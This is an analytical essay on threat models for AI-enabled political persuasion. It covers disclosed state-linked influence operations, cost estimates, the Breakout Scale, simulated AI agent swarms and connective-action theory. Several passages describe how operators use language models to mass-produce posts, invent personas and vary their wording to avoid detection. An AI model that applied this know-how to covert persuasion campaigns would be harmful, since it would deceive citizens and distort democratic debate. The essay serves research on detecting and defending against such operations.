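# Centralized and Crowd-Sourced AI Persuasion as Threat Models for Governance

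## Threat models and political persuasion with generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to written instructions. In centralized AI persuasion, one organization sets the message and controls its production with AI, either openly, as when a party runs a chatbot for undecided voters under its own name, or covertly, as when a foreign ministry runs thousands of fake accounts. In crowd-sourced AI persuasion, many people make political content with AI on their own initiative, without being assigned a message. For example, a retired teacher might make a song that mocks the finance minister, or a student might make a poster of the opposition leader as a saint. Anyone who wants to limit the harm from either kind of persuasion needs a threat model, the security term for an account of how harm would come about.

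### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, their motive and means, the steps involved, and where defenders can interrupt those steps. The idea comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* in its security glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defense sides of, for example, a piece of data or a computer system.

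*Your Security Plan*, a guide from the American digital rights group EFF, teaches threat modeling with the example of a house. The householder lists what is worth protecting (jewelry, passports, photographs), who might take it, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and how much trouble is worth taking to prevent it. In a threat model of a burglary, the actor is a stranger, the motive is money, and the means are a crowbar and some idea of when the family is out. The steps are picking a house, forcing the door, finding the jewelry, getting away and selling it. The harm is the loss of things that insurance may not replace. Each step can be interrupted, for example by a neighbor who notices the stranger, a better lock, a safe, or a pawnbroker who asks for identification.

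The guide's list of possible thieves also includes roommates. A roommate may take the same ring and cause the same loss, but has a key, so the better lock doesn't help, though the safe still does. Changing one part of a threat model can make one defense useless without affecting another, and the only way to find out which defenses still work is to go through the steps.

Analysts of online politics have borrowed the method. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divided a hostile online operation into ten stages, beginning with the acquisition of assets such as email addresses and accounts, and argued that blocking any one stage disrupts at least part of the operation. Their hypothetical example is an influence operation, an organized effort to shape public opinion or political decisions that hides who is behind it or what they want. The operation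 registers fake accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them computer-generated faces and floods a social network with links to state media. Investigators who learn to spot that provider together with that type of face may catch the next batch of accounts before they post. By contrast, Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, described eight steps, including finding the divisions in a society and denying involvement afterwards, and argued that defenders have to disrupt several of them because the steps overlap and can come in any order.

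Both schemes assume there is somebody to disrupt. Nimmo and Hutchins wrote that they had not designed theirs for organic social movements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) raises the more general concern that the phrase "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, while some AI risks have no clear one. Crowd-sourced persuasion does have actors, but there are a very large number of them. Many have never met and mean no harm, and it isn't obvious that "actor" means the same thing for them as it does for a ministry. Schneier anticipated part of this problem in 2019, when he wrote that as more people took up the tactics of influence operations, deterring them "will require a different theory".

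### Persuasion, deception and amplification

A threat model of political persuasion has to explain what makes it harmful, because democracies depend on persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. It covers rational persuasion, which works through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. The paper also notes that political debate requires parties to give reasons for what they propose. A threat model that counted every AI-written argument as an attack would therefore include most of an ordinary election campaign.

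Amplification makes a message more visible or makes it look more popular, whatever the message is. Both amplification and persuasion can happen without deception, as cases in *Generative Propaganda* show. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. One Indian consultant deliberately made an AI image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that viewers would know it was not real, and thought that people who understood the narrative did not care. In Taiwan, the government mistranslated an alert about a satellite so that it reported a missile, and a flurry of differently worded AI posts followed. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such surges to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that nobody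 else gets through. The volume of posts can do harm even if none of them is false. Daepp and colleagues call this "distortion", a term that covers both pushing some narratives and crowding out others.

Astroturfing combines amplification with deception. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, define political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The name is a pun on a brand of artificial grass, and Political Dictionary's *Astroturfing* entry traces the term to the American politician Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 dismissed a pile of letters as "generated mail". Even if every letter in such a pile is accurate, the reader is left with the false belief that many unconnected people felt strongly enough to write.

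*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. In this account, manipulation always causes process harm because it bypasses a person's ability to reason, but it causes outcome harm only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off for it. In the paper's experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed minds, so counting manipulative messages does not measure outcome harm. The EU's AI Act applies an outcome test, prohibiting certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

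According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a case that combines the two, in which a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

Two further harms can arise even when every message is true. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, observe that propaganda conceals who is behind a message and why it reached a particular person. A reader can lack that knowledge even when the message is factual. The second harm is the power elites could gain over public opinion, even if they told only the truth. In the economic model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), the public's preferences become "something closer to a choice variable for elites" as persuasion gets cheaper. The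 model is theoretical and does not measure how far any real elite can move opinion.

### What generative AI makes cheaper

Organized persuasion at scale predates generative AI, but it used to need many people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, most of them cheerleading meant to change the subject. Simple automated accounts, or bots, added volume. USC Viterbi's *Fake Tweets, Real Consequences* (2016) reported that bots posted 3.8 million, or 19%, of the 20 million tweets about the 2016 US election that researchers analyzed. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) noted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that investigators often found campaigns because they repeated the same text.

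AI developers who model misuse compare what an actor can do with a model against what the same actor could already do with existing tools; Google DeepMind describes this approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For short social media posts, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, did the arithmetic. Press reports on Russian operations suggested wages of roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour for somewhere between 5 and 25 posts an hour, which gave Musser an average of 44 cents for a post that a person writes by hand. A language model could draft one for about a cent, but in most campaigns somebody would have to check it. Suppose the checker gets through drafts α times as fast as a writer writes posts, and a share p of the drafts is usable. A usable post then costs, in dollars,

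(0.44/α + 0.01) / p

If a checker works four times as fast as a writer and half the drafts are usable, each usable draft costs 24 cents, a little over half the price of writing by hand. The saving disappears if only about one draft in four is usable. Across the range of checking speeds Musser considered plausible, the break-even point is also about 25%, and a highly reliable model cuts the cost of content by up to 70%. Most of the remaining cost is the checker's wage, so better drafts matter more than cheaper computing. An operator who only wants to distract may not care about quality and can do without the checker.

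Generative AI lowers the cost of translation, images, video and varied wording as well as writing. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on real Russian, Chinese and Iranian state content, describes current models as able to write persuasive posts in dozens of languages for very little money. Translation errors used to expose foreign operators. Taiwanese defenders told Daepp and colleagues that mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones had long given them away. Images and video have also become cheaper, and an Indian consultant showed the researchers how to prompt a model to turn what would once have been a text message into a video. An Indian influencer explained that repetitive captions get noticed as sponsored, and that ChatGPT varies them more than a hired writer does.

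Musser's estimate leaves out the accounts and channels that carry the posts, which can cost an operation more than the text. The saving of 20 cents a post also applies only to operations that pay writers. The student with the poster can now make something that was previously out of reach, and this change shows up in who takes part. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. Shaping public opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, most cases needed very little technical skill, and the people involved included private citizens as well as political figures. News coverage favors striking cases, so these percentages may not hold for unreported misuse.

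### Who stands between a message and a voter

Goldstein and colleagues list four requirements for an AI-driven influence operation: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the output affects. Different bodies control the points at which such an operation could be stopped.

An AI provider, a company that develops a generative model and offers access to it, receives users' requests, so it can refuse some of them, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can't do this when people run an open-weight model themselves, since anyone can download the model's parameters and use it without the developer seeing how. Musser found that monitoring by providers does little to raise a propagandist's costs when a good open alternative exists. Olejnik (2025) showed in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models on ordinary hardware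 can already produce coherent political messaging in the voice of an invented persona.

A platform is a service, such as a social network, where people post and distribute content. It has access to accounts and, to some extent, to information about which ones behave alike, but not to the prompts used to generate posts. It can remove posts, limit their spread or label them. Goldstein and colleagues expected platforms to have trouble telling whether a campaign used a language model unless AI developers helped them.

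Election authorities run elections and, in some countries, enforce campaign rules. They deal mostly with candidates, parties and registered advertisers, whom they can identify. Their power depends on what the law allows and where it applies. In Taiwan, sharing a deepfake of a candidate can bring a prison sentence, but Daepp and colleagues doubt that such penalties deter a content farm in a country with no interest in prosecuting it.

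### The case for two threat models

The argument for treating centralized and crowd-sourced AI persuasion as separate threats has four steps, three premises and a conclusion.

1. They have different actors. Centralized persuasion has an organization with a goal and a budget. Crowd-sourced persuasion has many people with their own reasons, who may still add up to a political force (political scientists study this as connective action).
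2. They have different points of interruption. Defenders can expose an organization, close its accounts or go after its money. A crowd has no center to remove.
3. They do different harm. An organization can gain hidden or excessive power over opinion. A crowd's harm, if there is any, builds up from many small acts.
4. Therefore they need different measures.

The interviews by Daepp and colleagues give some support to the premise about actors. Indian influencers often made their use of AI obvious because they feared arrest and damage to their reputations, while anonymous troll groups and foreign content farms faced much less risk. But in that evidence, the actors differ in whether others can identify them. A domestic party and a well-known influencer are both identifiable, although one is an organization and the other may be acting alone.

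Olejnik recommends that defenders trying to interrupt AI persuasion focus less on restricting access to models and more on finding campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them. This advice assumes coordination, which spontaneous users lack. Only the AI provider and the platform are left to stop them, and both would be acting against individuals who may have broken no rule. Marchal and colleagues describe a good deal of AI use that is neither openly malicious nor against the tools' terms of service, but they think it could still make people distrust digital information in general, a harm that is hard to attribute to anyone.

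The three preceding premises are also not enough to support the conclusion. A label on AI-made video, for example, might work equally well whoever made the video. The three differences support separate measures only where they change what a measure can achieve.

Real cases fall along a range between centralized and crowd-sourced persuasion, depending mostly on who decides what the message says. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) uses the term cyborg propaganda for campaigns in which a central hub generates messages with AI and real people post them from their own accounts. These campaigns fall near the middle of the range. Some of the people posting fully believe the messages, and some may post for pay, as the posters Indian operators hired did. A supporter who rewrites the hub's draft and adds a complaint about the local hospital moves the message somewhat toward the crowd-sourced end.

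## Centralized AI influence operations

A centralized AI influence operation is a covert form of centralized persuasion in which the organization that sets the message hides its identity or purpose, and AI does at least part of the work of producing the message.

Much of the detailed public evidence on centralized AI influence operations in 2026 comes from OpenAI, which closes the accounts it links to them and then publishes what it saw. The company sees only the prompts sent to its own models, so it learns little about operations that rely on other models. It can also have a stake in the issue a campaign targets. One campaign it exposed criticized data centers, which OpenAI has sought money to build, as CyberScoop's article on that campaign (2026) pointed out.

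*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates such campaigns on a computer in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Seven steps are enough to follow the real cases: objective, audience research, content, personas or front organizations, distribution, measurement and adjustment.

### Objective and audience research

A centralized influence operation starts with a sponsor who has a goal and can pay to pursue it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives an idea of what such operations might cost. In one case, the main user worked for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. This user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election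 interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they may have been only sales talk.

A contractor can run an influence operation for a client. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Such a campaign is still centralized because the contractor's staff produce what the client wants.

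In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The six-part plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT declined, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

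AI is more useful for audience research. The Rybar user asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon. The Data Center Bandwagon team used ChatGPT to edit a work report on how Facebook's groups, recommendations and advertising tools could help them reach new audiences. The Chinese police-linked user described teams that monitored and profiled their targets with AI, mostly open-weight models run on their own machines.

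Choosing a grievance that will catch on takes judgment, but the operators of Data Center Bandwagon mostly used an existing one. Many Americans already complained that AI was raising their electricity bills, and the operation repeated the complaint in posts that linked to legitimate news stories. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the debate existed before the operation joined it.

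### Content

AI changes this step most. Operators in these cases typically wrote a prompt in their own language and received a batch of short comments in another. In Data Center Bandwagon, they requested comic strips about electricity prices. In "Tech and Tariffs", a second Chinese campaign in the same report, they requested cartoons showing President Trump but not Xi Jinping. In *Cheap Tricks*, the network analysis firm Graphika's study of influence campaigns, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production while the quality stayed low.

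Two Russian operations got their most credible material from sources other than AI. One promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operation used ChatGPT only to write the social media posts that advertised the articles. The other operation, one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), ran a Social Research Center in Latin America that published more than 60 articles. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) notes that many of them contained original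 research by real people.

OpenAI named that second operation "Dark Clark", and it is a borderline case of an AI influence operation. Its staff mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. But they did use it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The definition therefore covers Dark Clark, though most of the operation would have worked without a language model.

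Operators also use AI to avoid detection. They ask for text that does not sound foreign or machine-written, and they try to make the accounts they control look unconnected. These efforts often fail. For example, an article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", leaving the Slavic word for a traffic light untranslated.

### Personas and front organizations

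AI can invent an apparent author for a message at almost no cost. Data Center Bandwagon's operators posed as Americans from many backgrounds, and they approached a YouTuber who was a former Chinese police officer by posing as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks. The Iranian campaign in OpenAI's October report, "Bogus Bylines", used seven fake journalists to pitch articles to editors. A Russian-origin campaign in Africa published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library, and his portrait also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

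An institution is more convincing than a persona but takes more work to create. The Burke Institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Fortune (2026) found that some of the other listed experts had died before the institute was founded, and one living author learned from Fortune's reporter that the site was using her name. The institute rejected the claim that it was illegitimate. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

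Dark Clark went furthest, hiring researchers in Latin America under the name Mia Clark, paying their salaries and directing their work. OpenAI concluded that these employees acted in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. AI can write a fictitious employer's emails, but it does not remove the cost of paying staff.

### Distribution

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting people to see it.

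The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text. Six tweets are a small sample, though. The larger account also had about 730 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, which suggests that other factors played a part, possibly X's recommendations or the wording.

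An influence operation can reach an audience without building its own. It can pay for one, as Rybar proposed to do in French-language media. It can offer free articles to editors who need them, as Bogus Bylines did. It can deceive people into creating news. Dark Clark's operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from a fake education office, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. By the operators' account, some schools complied and sent photographs. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

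The school emails exploited an old quarrel and teachers' habit of obeying the education office. The same messages could have been faxed in 1995. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes OpenAI's observation that operations that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

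### Measurement and adjustment

Operators have to show results to whoever pays them, and several used ChatGPT to write the reports, which is why OpenAI knows so much about their work. The Chinese police-linked user polished periodic updates on what the user called "cyber special operations". One draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and others referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. Another update recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

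That figure is believable because it is unflattering. But Dark Clark's staff took credit for events that had nothing to do with them, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Employees whose jobs depend on having influence have a strong incentive to report it, and AI makes it easier to write those reports well, so the client may be nearly as badly informed about the results as the public.

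It is also hard to tell whether the larger AI influence operations aimed at Taiwan have worked. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson revealed leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which a Lawfare podcast presented as evidence that sophisticated AI-driven operations were already under way in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A contractor's documents are good evidence of what it built and offered, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved. Defenders interviewed by Daepp and colleagues did see waves of AI posts around Taiwan's January 2024 election. Voters elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, but that result can't settle whether the posts had any effect, because nobody knows what the margin would have been without them.

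In the case reports, people adjusted the campaigns by hand and slowly. The anti-Takaichi campaign launched a hashtag in October meaning "right-wing symbiont" and had replaced it with a more natural Japanese phrase by November. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. In the Godsin campaign, a manager sent edits and detailed feedback in Russian, and the operator pasted them into ChatGPT.

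### The Breakout Scale

To compare cases, OpenAI uses a measure that Nimmo proposed in 2020, before joining the company, in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It relies on evidence that outsiders can observe and check, and it sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
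3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale ranks operations by the kind of boundary they cross, such as reaching mainstream media, so an article that few people read can outrank a tweet that 150,000 people saw. In early 2025, authorities in Argentina arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, and an operation with workers in several countries set out to defend him. Its Facebook pages posed as local news outlets and typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts got fewer than ten reactions each. Those numbers alone would put it at the bottom of the scale, but OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four because some of its articles appeared on regional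 Argentine news sites. Rybar had 1.4 million subscribers but ranked lower, at the top of Category Three, because no mainstream outlet had repeated its material.

OpenAI's six main cases of 2026 compare as follows. The score of 2 for Data Center Bandwagon is an inference. CyberScoop reported that the two campaigns in the June report scored 1 and 2, and OpenAI gave Tech and Tariffs a 1.

| Operation | Observed reach | Category |
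|---|---|---|
| Rybar content farm (Russia) | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch; no mainstream coverage seen | Top of 3 |
| Police-linked "cyber special operations" (China) | Four views at most for any of the Takaichi videos found; some success claimed against dissidents | No score |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | No meaningful spread beyond its own accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Few views for most posts; roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low 3 |
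| Dark Clark (Russia) | False claims that drew fact-checks and official denials; stories in the Peruvian and Polish press | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers; little response to comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The two operations that relied on real researchers and real editors scored highest, and the one that relied most on fake accounts scored lowest.

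The dissidents in the second row point to a weakness in the scale. It is built around spread, so a campaign to silence one person, which only has to reach that person, would score close to nothing even if it worked perfectly. According to the Chinese user's updates, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. They also claimed to have posted insults against another critic, Hui Bo, provoked angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints about those replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for Hui's name brought up impostors.

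*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fails for those that don't need wide exposure. Its main example is an operation that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, which used fake personas to promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic called for new measures of relationship building and integration into communities. The paper's replacement framework would also count one-to-one conversations between people and AI systems, and the information that models carry.

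The criticism correctly identifies a gap, but it will be hard to fill. Investigators can easily count platforms and look for news coverage, but to find out whether a friendly stranger in a hobby group has slowly changed the members' politics, they would need private messages and some record of the members' earlier beliefs. OpenAI's reports suggest a modest improvement: recording an operation's goal alongside its score, so that a failed viral campaign and the harassment of a single exile can be told apart even if both score 1.

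### AI swarms

The most worrying forecast about centralized persuasion concerns AI swarms. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, who also co-wrote *IO Factory*, are among those who have made it. In a swarm, many AI agents with memory, tools and social media accounts would keep stable identities while pursuing one campaign goal. Each account would write in its own voice and join conversations at its own time, so only the pattern across accounts would reveal the coordination. The agents would also adjust their approach to how people react and, unlike older bots, could hold a conversation.

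Several pieces of this already exist. Rybar's user produced batches of comments that then appeared under unrelated accounts. The Data Center Bandwagon team asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The closest example of automated conversation in OpenAI's February report is a romance scam from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist chatted with Indonesian men. It then passed them to Telegram, where human scammers and automated software both worked to get their money.

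Persistent AI agents that run and revise a political campaign without a human manager are still a projection. In OpenAI's cases, people did the work that a swarm of such agents would take over. The Rudnev campaign's instructions to a user in Pakistan required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The Chinese effort involved hundreds of staff. These cases are only weak evidence that swarms don't exist, because OpenAI's records would not include an operation that used open-weight models.

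Olejnik and colleagues built their simulator to study such campaigns before they turn up on real platforms. It contains a mock social network with 10,000 simulated civilians, to which the experimenters add 1,000 AI operators and a hidden manager that sends them instructions. Each civilian holds a score from 0 to 10 on a question such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, the score changes by

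Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is another AI model's rating of how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, and r is a factor that shrinks with repeated exposure to the same post. λ is a rate set for the topic, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the rating model's confidence. Because the factors multiply, a post from a source the civilian doesn't trust at all has no effect.

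The team ran each design 13 times with the operators and 13 times without, and measured the extra movement in the campaign's direction. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 points more than in the runs without operators, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more. All three differences were statistically significant, but the formula assumes that messages move people, so the test confirms only that the operators got enough relevant posts in front of the civilians. There was one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that few real campaigns could reach. The paper states that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

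The simulation is better evidence on feasibility. It used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, and a larger test had 10,000 operators among 100,000 civilians. So software can already coordinate thousands of agents on a mock network whose rules allow them to post. On a real platform, the agents would also have to keep their accounts open and find people who wanted to talk to them.

### Open campaigns

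Parties and candidates go through most of the same steps as covert operations, but in public. They choose a goal, study voters, make advertisements, buy airtime or online placement, and watch the polls. AI can replace part of a film crew and produce a version of an advertisement for every district. Campaigns still have to pay for airtime, so distribution limits a small campaign much as it limits a small covert operation.

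A political party that uses AI to advertise in its own name needs no fake personas or front organizations, and viewers can discount its message as they discount any party's. Some election authorities can also require a notice that AI made the advertisement. The remaining dangers are false content and the power of a well-funded message.

A party that publishes an AI-written attack on its rival's tax plan is advertising, but if it pays fifty influencers to post the same attack as their own opinion, it is running an influence operation, because readers no longer know who is behind it. The choice of tools doesn't distinguish the two either. Data Center Bandwagon's operators planned to combine ordinary posts with paid Facebook advertisements, as any legitimate campaign would.

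### One person with a laptop

Olejnik's earlier finding that small models on ordinary hardware can speak convincingly as an invented persona complicates the definition of centralized persuasion, which requires an organization. Suppose one man with no staff, sponsor or budget runs forty invented voters who all oppose a new bridge toll. Software on his laptop writes and publishes their posts, and the only running cost is electricity.

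One man posing as forty objectors to a toll would count as crowd-sourced persuasion, like a student making a poster, if operations were classified by the size of the actor, but as centralized persuasion, like a ministry's, if they were classified by how many people choose the message. The second test, under which one person can count as an organization, is better for two reasons. The man deceives readers as a ministry would, since they believe that forty people care about the toll. Stopping him also stops all forty voices, whereas silencing one of forty real objectors leaves thirty-nine.

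The lone operator is nonetheless harder to catch than the ministry. He has no client or superior, so he doesn't write status reports, the kind of document that revealed much of what OpenAI knows about Dark Clark and the Chinese police-linked teams. Investigators have no contractors to expose or salary payments to trace. If he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no AI provider can ban him. That leaves the platform, which can still notice that the forty accounts behave alike.

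His weakness is reaching an audience, because new accounts have few followers. The Rybar tweet from the account with 827 followers got 57 views. He could get around this by patiently joining local groups and making friends there under forty names, the kind of operation the Breakout Scale would not capture.

Someone who appears to be a lone operator may also be working with others. OpenAI banned just one ChatGPT account in the Godsin case, and an investigator who saw only its English prompts might have mistaken the user for a freelance commentator with strong views on Africa. The manager's involvement was visible only because the user sometimes pasted in the Russian instructions.

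## Connective action as a theory of crowd-sourced persuasion

Ministries and parties can pay for persuasion, but a retired teacher might write a song about the finance minister without being paid, even though the song will almost certainly not bring the minister down. A threat model of crowd-sourced persuasion has to explain why people do this, because AI changes some of their reasons and not others. The best-developed explanation comes from research on protest, where the question is much older.

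### The free-rider problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect that most people won't help win a benefit that their whole group would enjoy, such as a lower tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the conditions under which people have an incentive to leave the work to others: what each member receives depends mainly on what everyone else contributes, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's. Suppose a million drivers would gain if a march persuaded the government to scrap a bridge toll. A driver who stays at home crosses free if the march succeeds and has lost nothing if it fails. If every driver reasons this way, nobody marches and they all keep paying.

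The problem gets worse as the group grows. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the project will fail if they back out, but a thousand neighbors will each look for an excuse not to help. Olson argued that small, close-knit interests therefore tend to beat large, loose majorities in a democracy. A large group could still act if contributors got something others didn't, such as the discounted insurance some unions offer their members. But somebody has to arrange these benefits, so on this view large-scale action usually needs a formal organization.

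Olson's argument predicts that centralized political content will dominate, because an organization can reward the people who make it. But people are not purely calculating. They sometimes contribute because they care what others think of them and want to think well of themselves, though experiments suggest that this motive weakens in larger groups. Some people also hold back even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate being taken advantage of by people who do nothing.

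### Personal action frames

The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg replied in a 2012 article that sharing personal content can be its own reward, because people get to express themselves and their friends may respond, whether or not the cause succeeds. Free riders miss this reward because they don't post. In their later book, *The Logic of Connective Action*, Bennett and Segerberg describe a public that has drifted away from unions, parties and churches since about the 1970s but still has grievances in common. These people will not join an organization or take on a group identity if it means compromising their own beliefs, but they will pass on a cause that they can make their own. Connective action is large-scale political action that grows out of this kind of sharing.

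Connective action depends on personal action frames. In the study of social movements, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that gives people a shared idea of what is wrong and who should act. A personal action frame is simple enough for each person to adapt and pass on in their own words.

The standard example of connective action is "We are the 99%", the slogan of the 2011 Occupy protests against inequality. Journalists had pressed for a single demand, but the protesters had given dozens, from "end war" to "stop greed, free weed". With the slogan, they didn't have to choose. It spread on Tumblr, where people posted photographs of themselves holding up their own stories. One teenager with type 1 diabetes asked how she could afford college when she might not be able to afford her insulin. People were still adding stories more than a year later.

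Two coalitions that protested around the 2009 G20 summit in London differed in how demanding their frames were. One, Put People First, had a name that a trade unionist, a climate campaigner and a churchgoer could all march under for different reasons. The other, G20 Meltdown, was anti-capitalist, and its supporters had to share much more of its view of the world. Put People First drew more protesters, press attention and links from other groups, while coverage of G20 Meltdown was scant and mostly hostile.

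In a review of Bennett and Segerberg's *The Logic of Connective Action*, Cao (2016) points out that Meltdown's radical politics may explain this result. A radical coalition may be unable to use a broad, friendly slogan, and the press may treat it badly whatever slogan it picks. The two coalitions differed in both frame and politics, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer test would put the same demand to similar people in a fixed wording and in an adaptable one.

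### Three types of action

Bennett and Segerberg sort large-scale action into three types, according to how much organizations do.

| Type | What organizations do | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action brokered by organizations | Settle their differences and agree on a common frame | Adopt the frame and often a group identity | G20 Meltdown |
| Connective action enabled by organizations | Offer a broad theme and the digital tools to spread it | Adapt the theme to their own concerns | Put People First |
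| Connective action enabled by crowds | Little or nothing | Share their own content, from which a theme may emerge | Occupy Wall Street |

These are ideal types, and real movements can fall between them. Occupy belongs in the bottom row, yet Adbusters, an activist organization in Vancouver, helped issue the original call to occupy Wall Street and designed the poster of a ballerina on the Wall Street bull. Movements can also change type. After police cleared Occupy's camps, its members quarreled over how to organize.

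Crowd-enabled campaigns can be expected to last longer than organizationally enabled ones, as two Twitter hashtags illustrate. Organizations ran #thewave for a climate protest in Britain, and it fell out of use soon after they stopped updating it. No single group dominated #cop15, which grew up around the Copenhagen climate summit, and it lasted a year because people kept finding new uses for it.

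Crowd-sourced AI persuasion is closest to the crowd-enabled type, and an openly run party campaign is closest to the brokered type. The organization-enabled type lies between these two. In Put People First, a campaign of this type, the organizers supplied a theme and supporters decided what to say about it, whereas in cyborg propaganda a hub supplies the words.

### When a post is worth the effort

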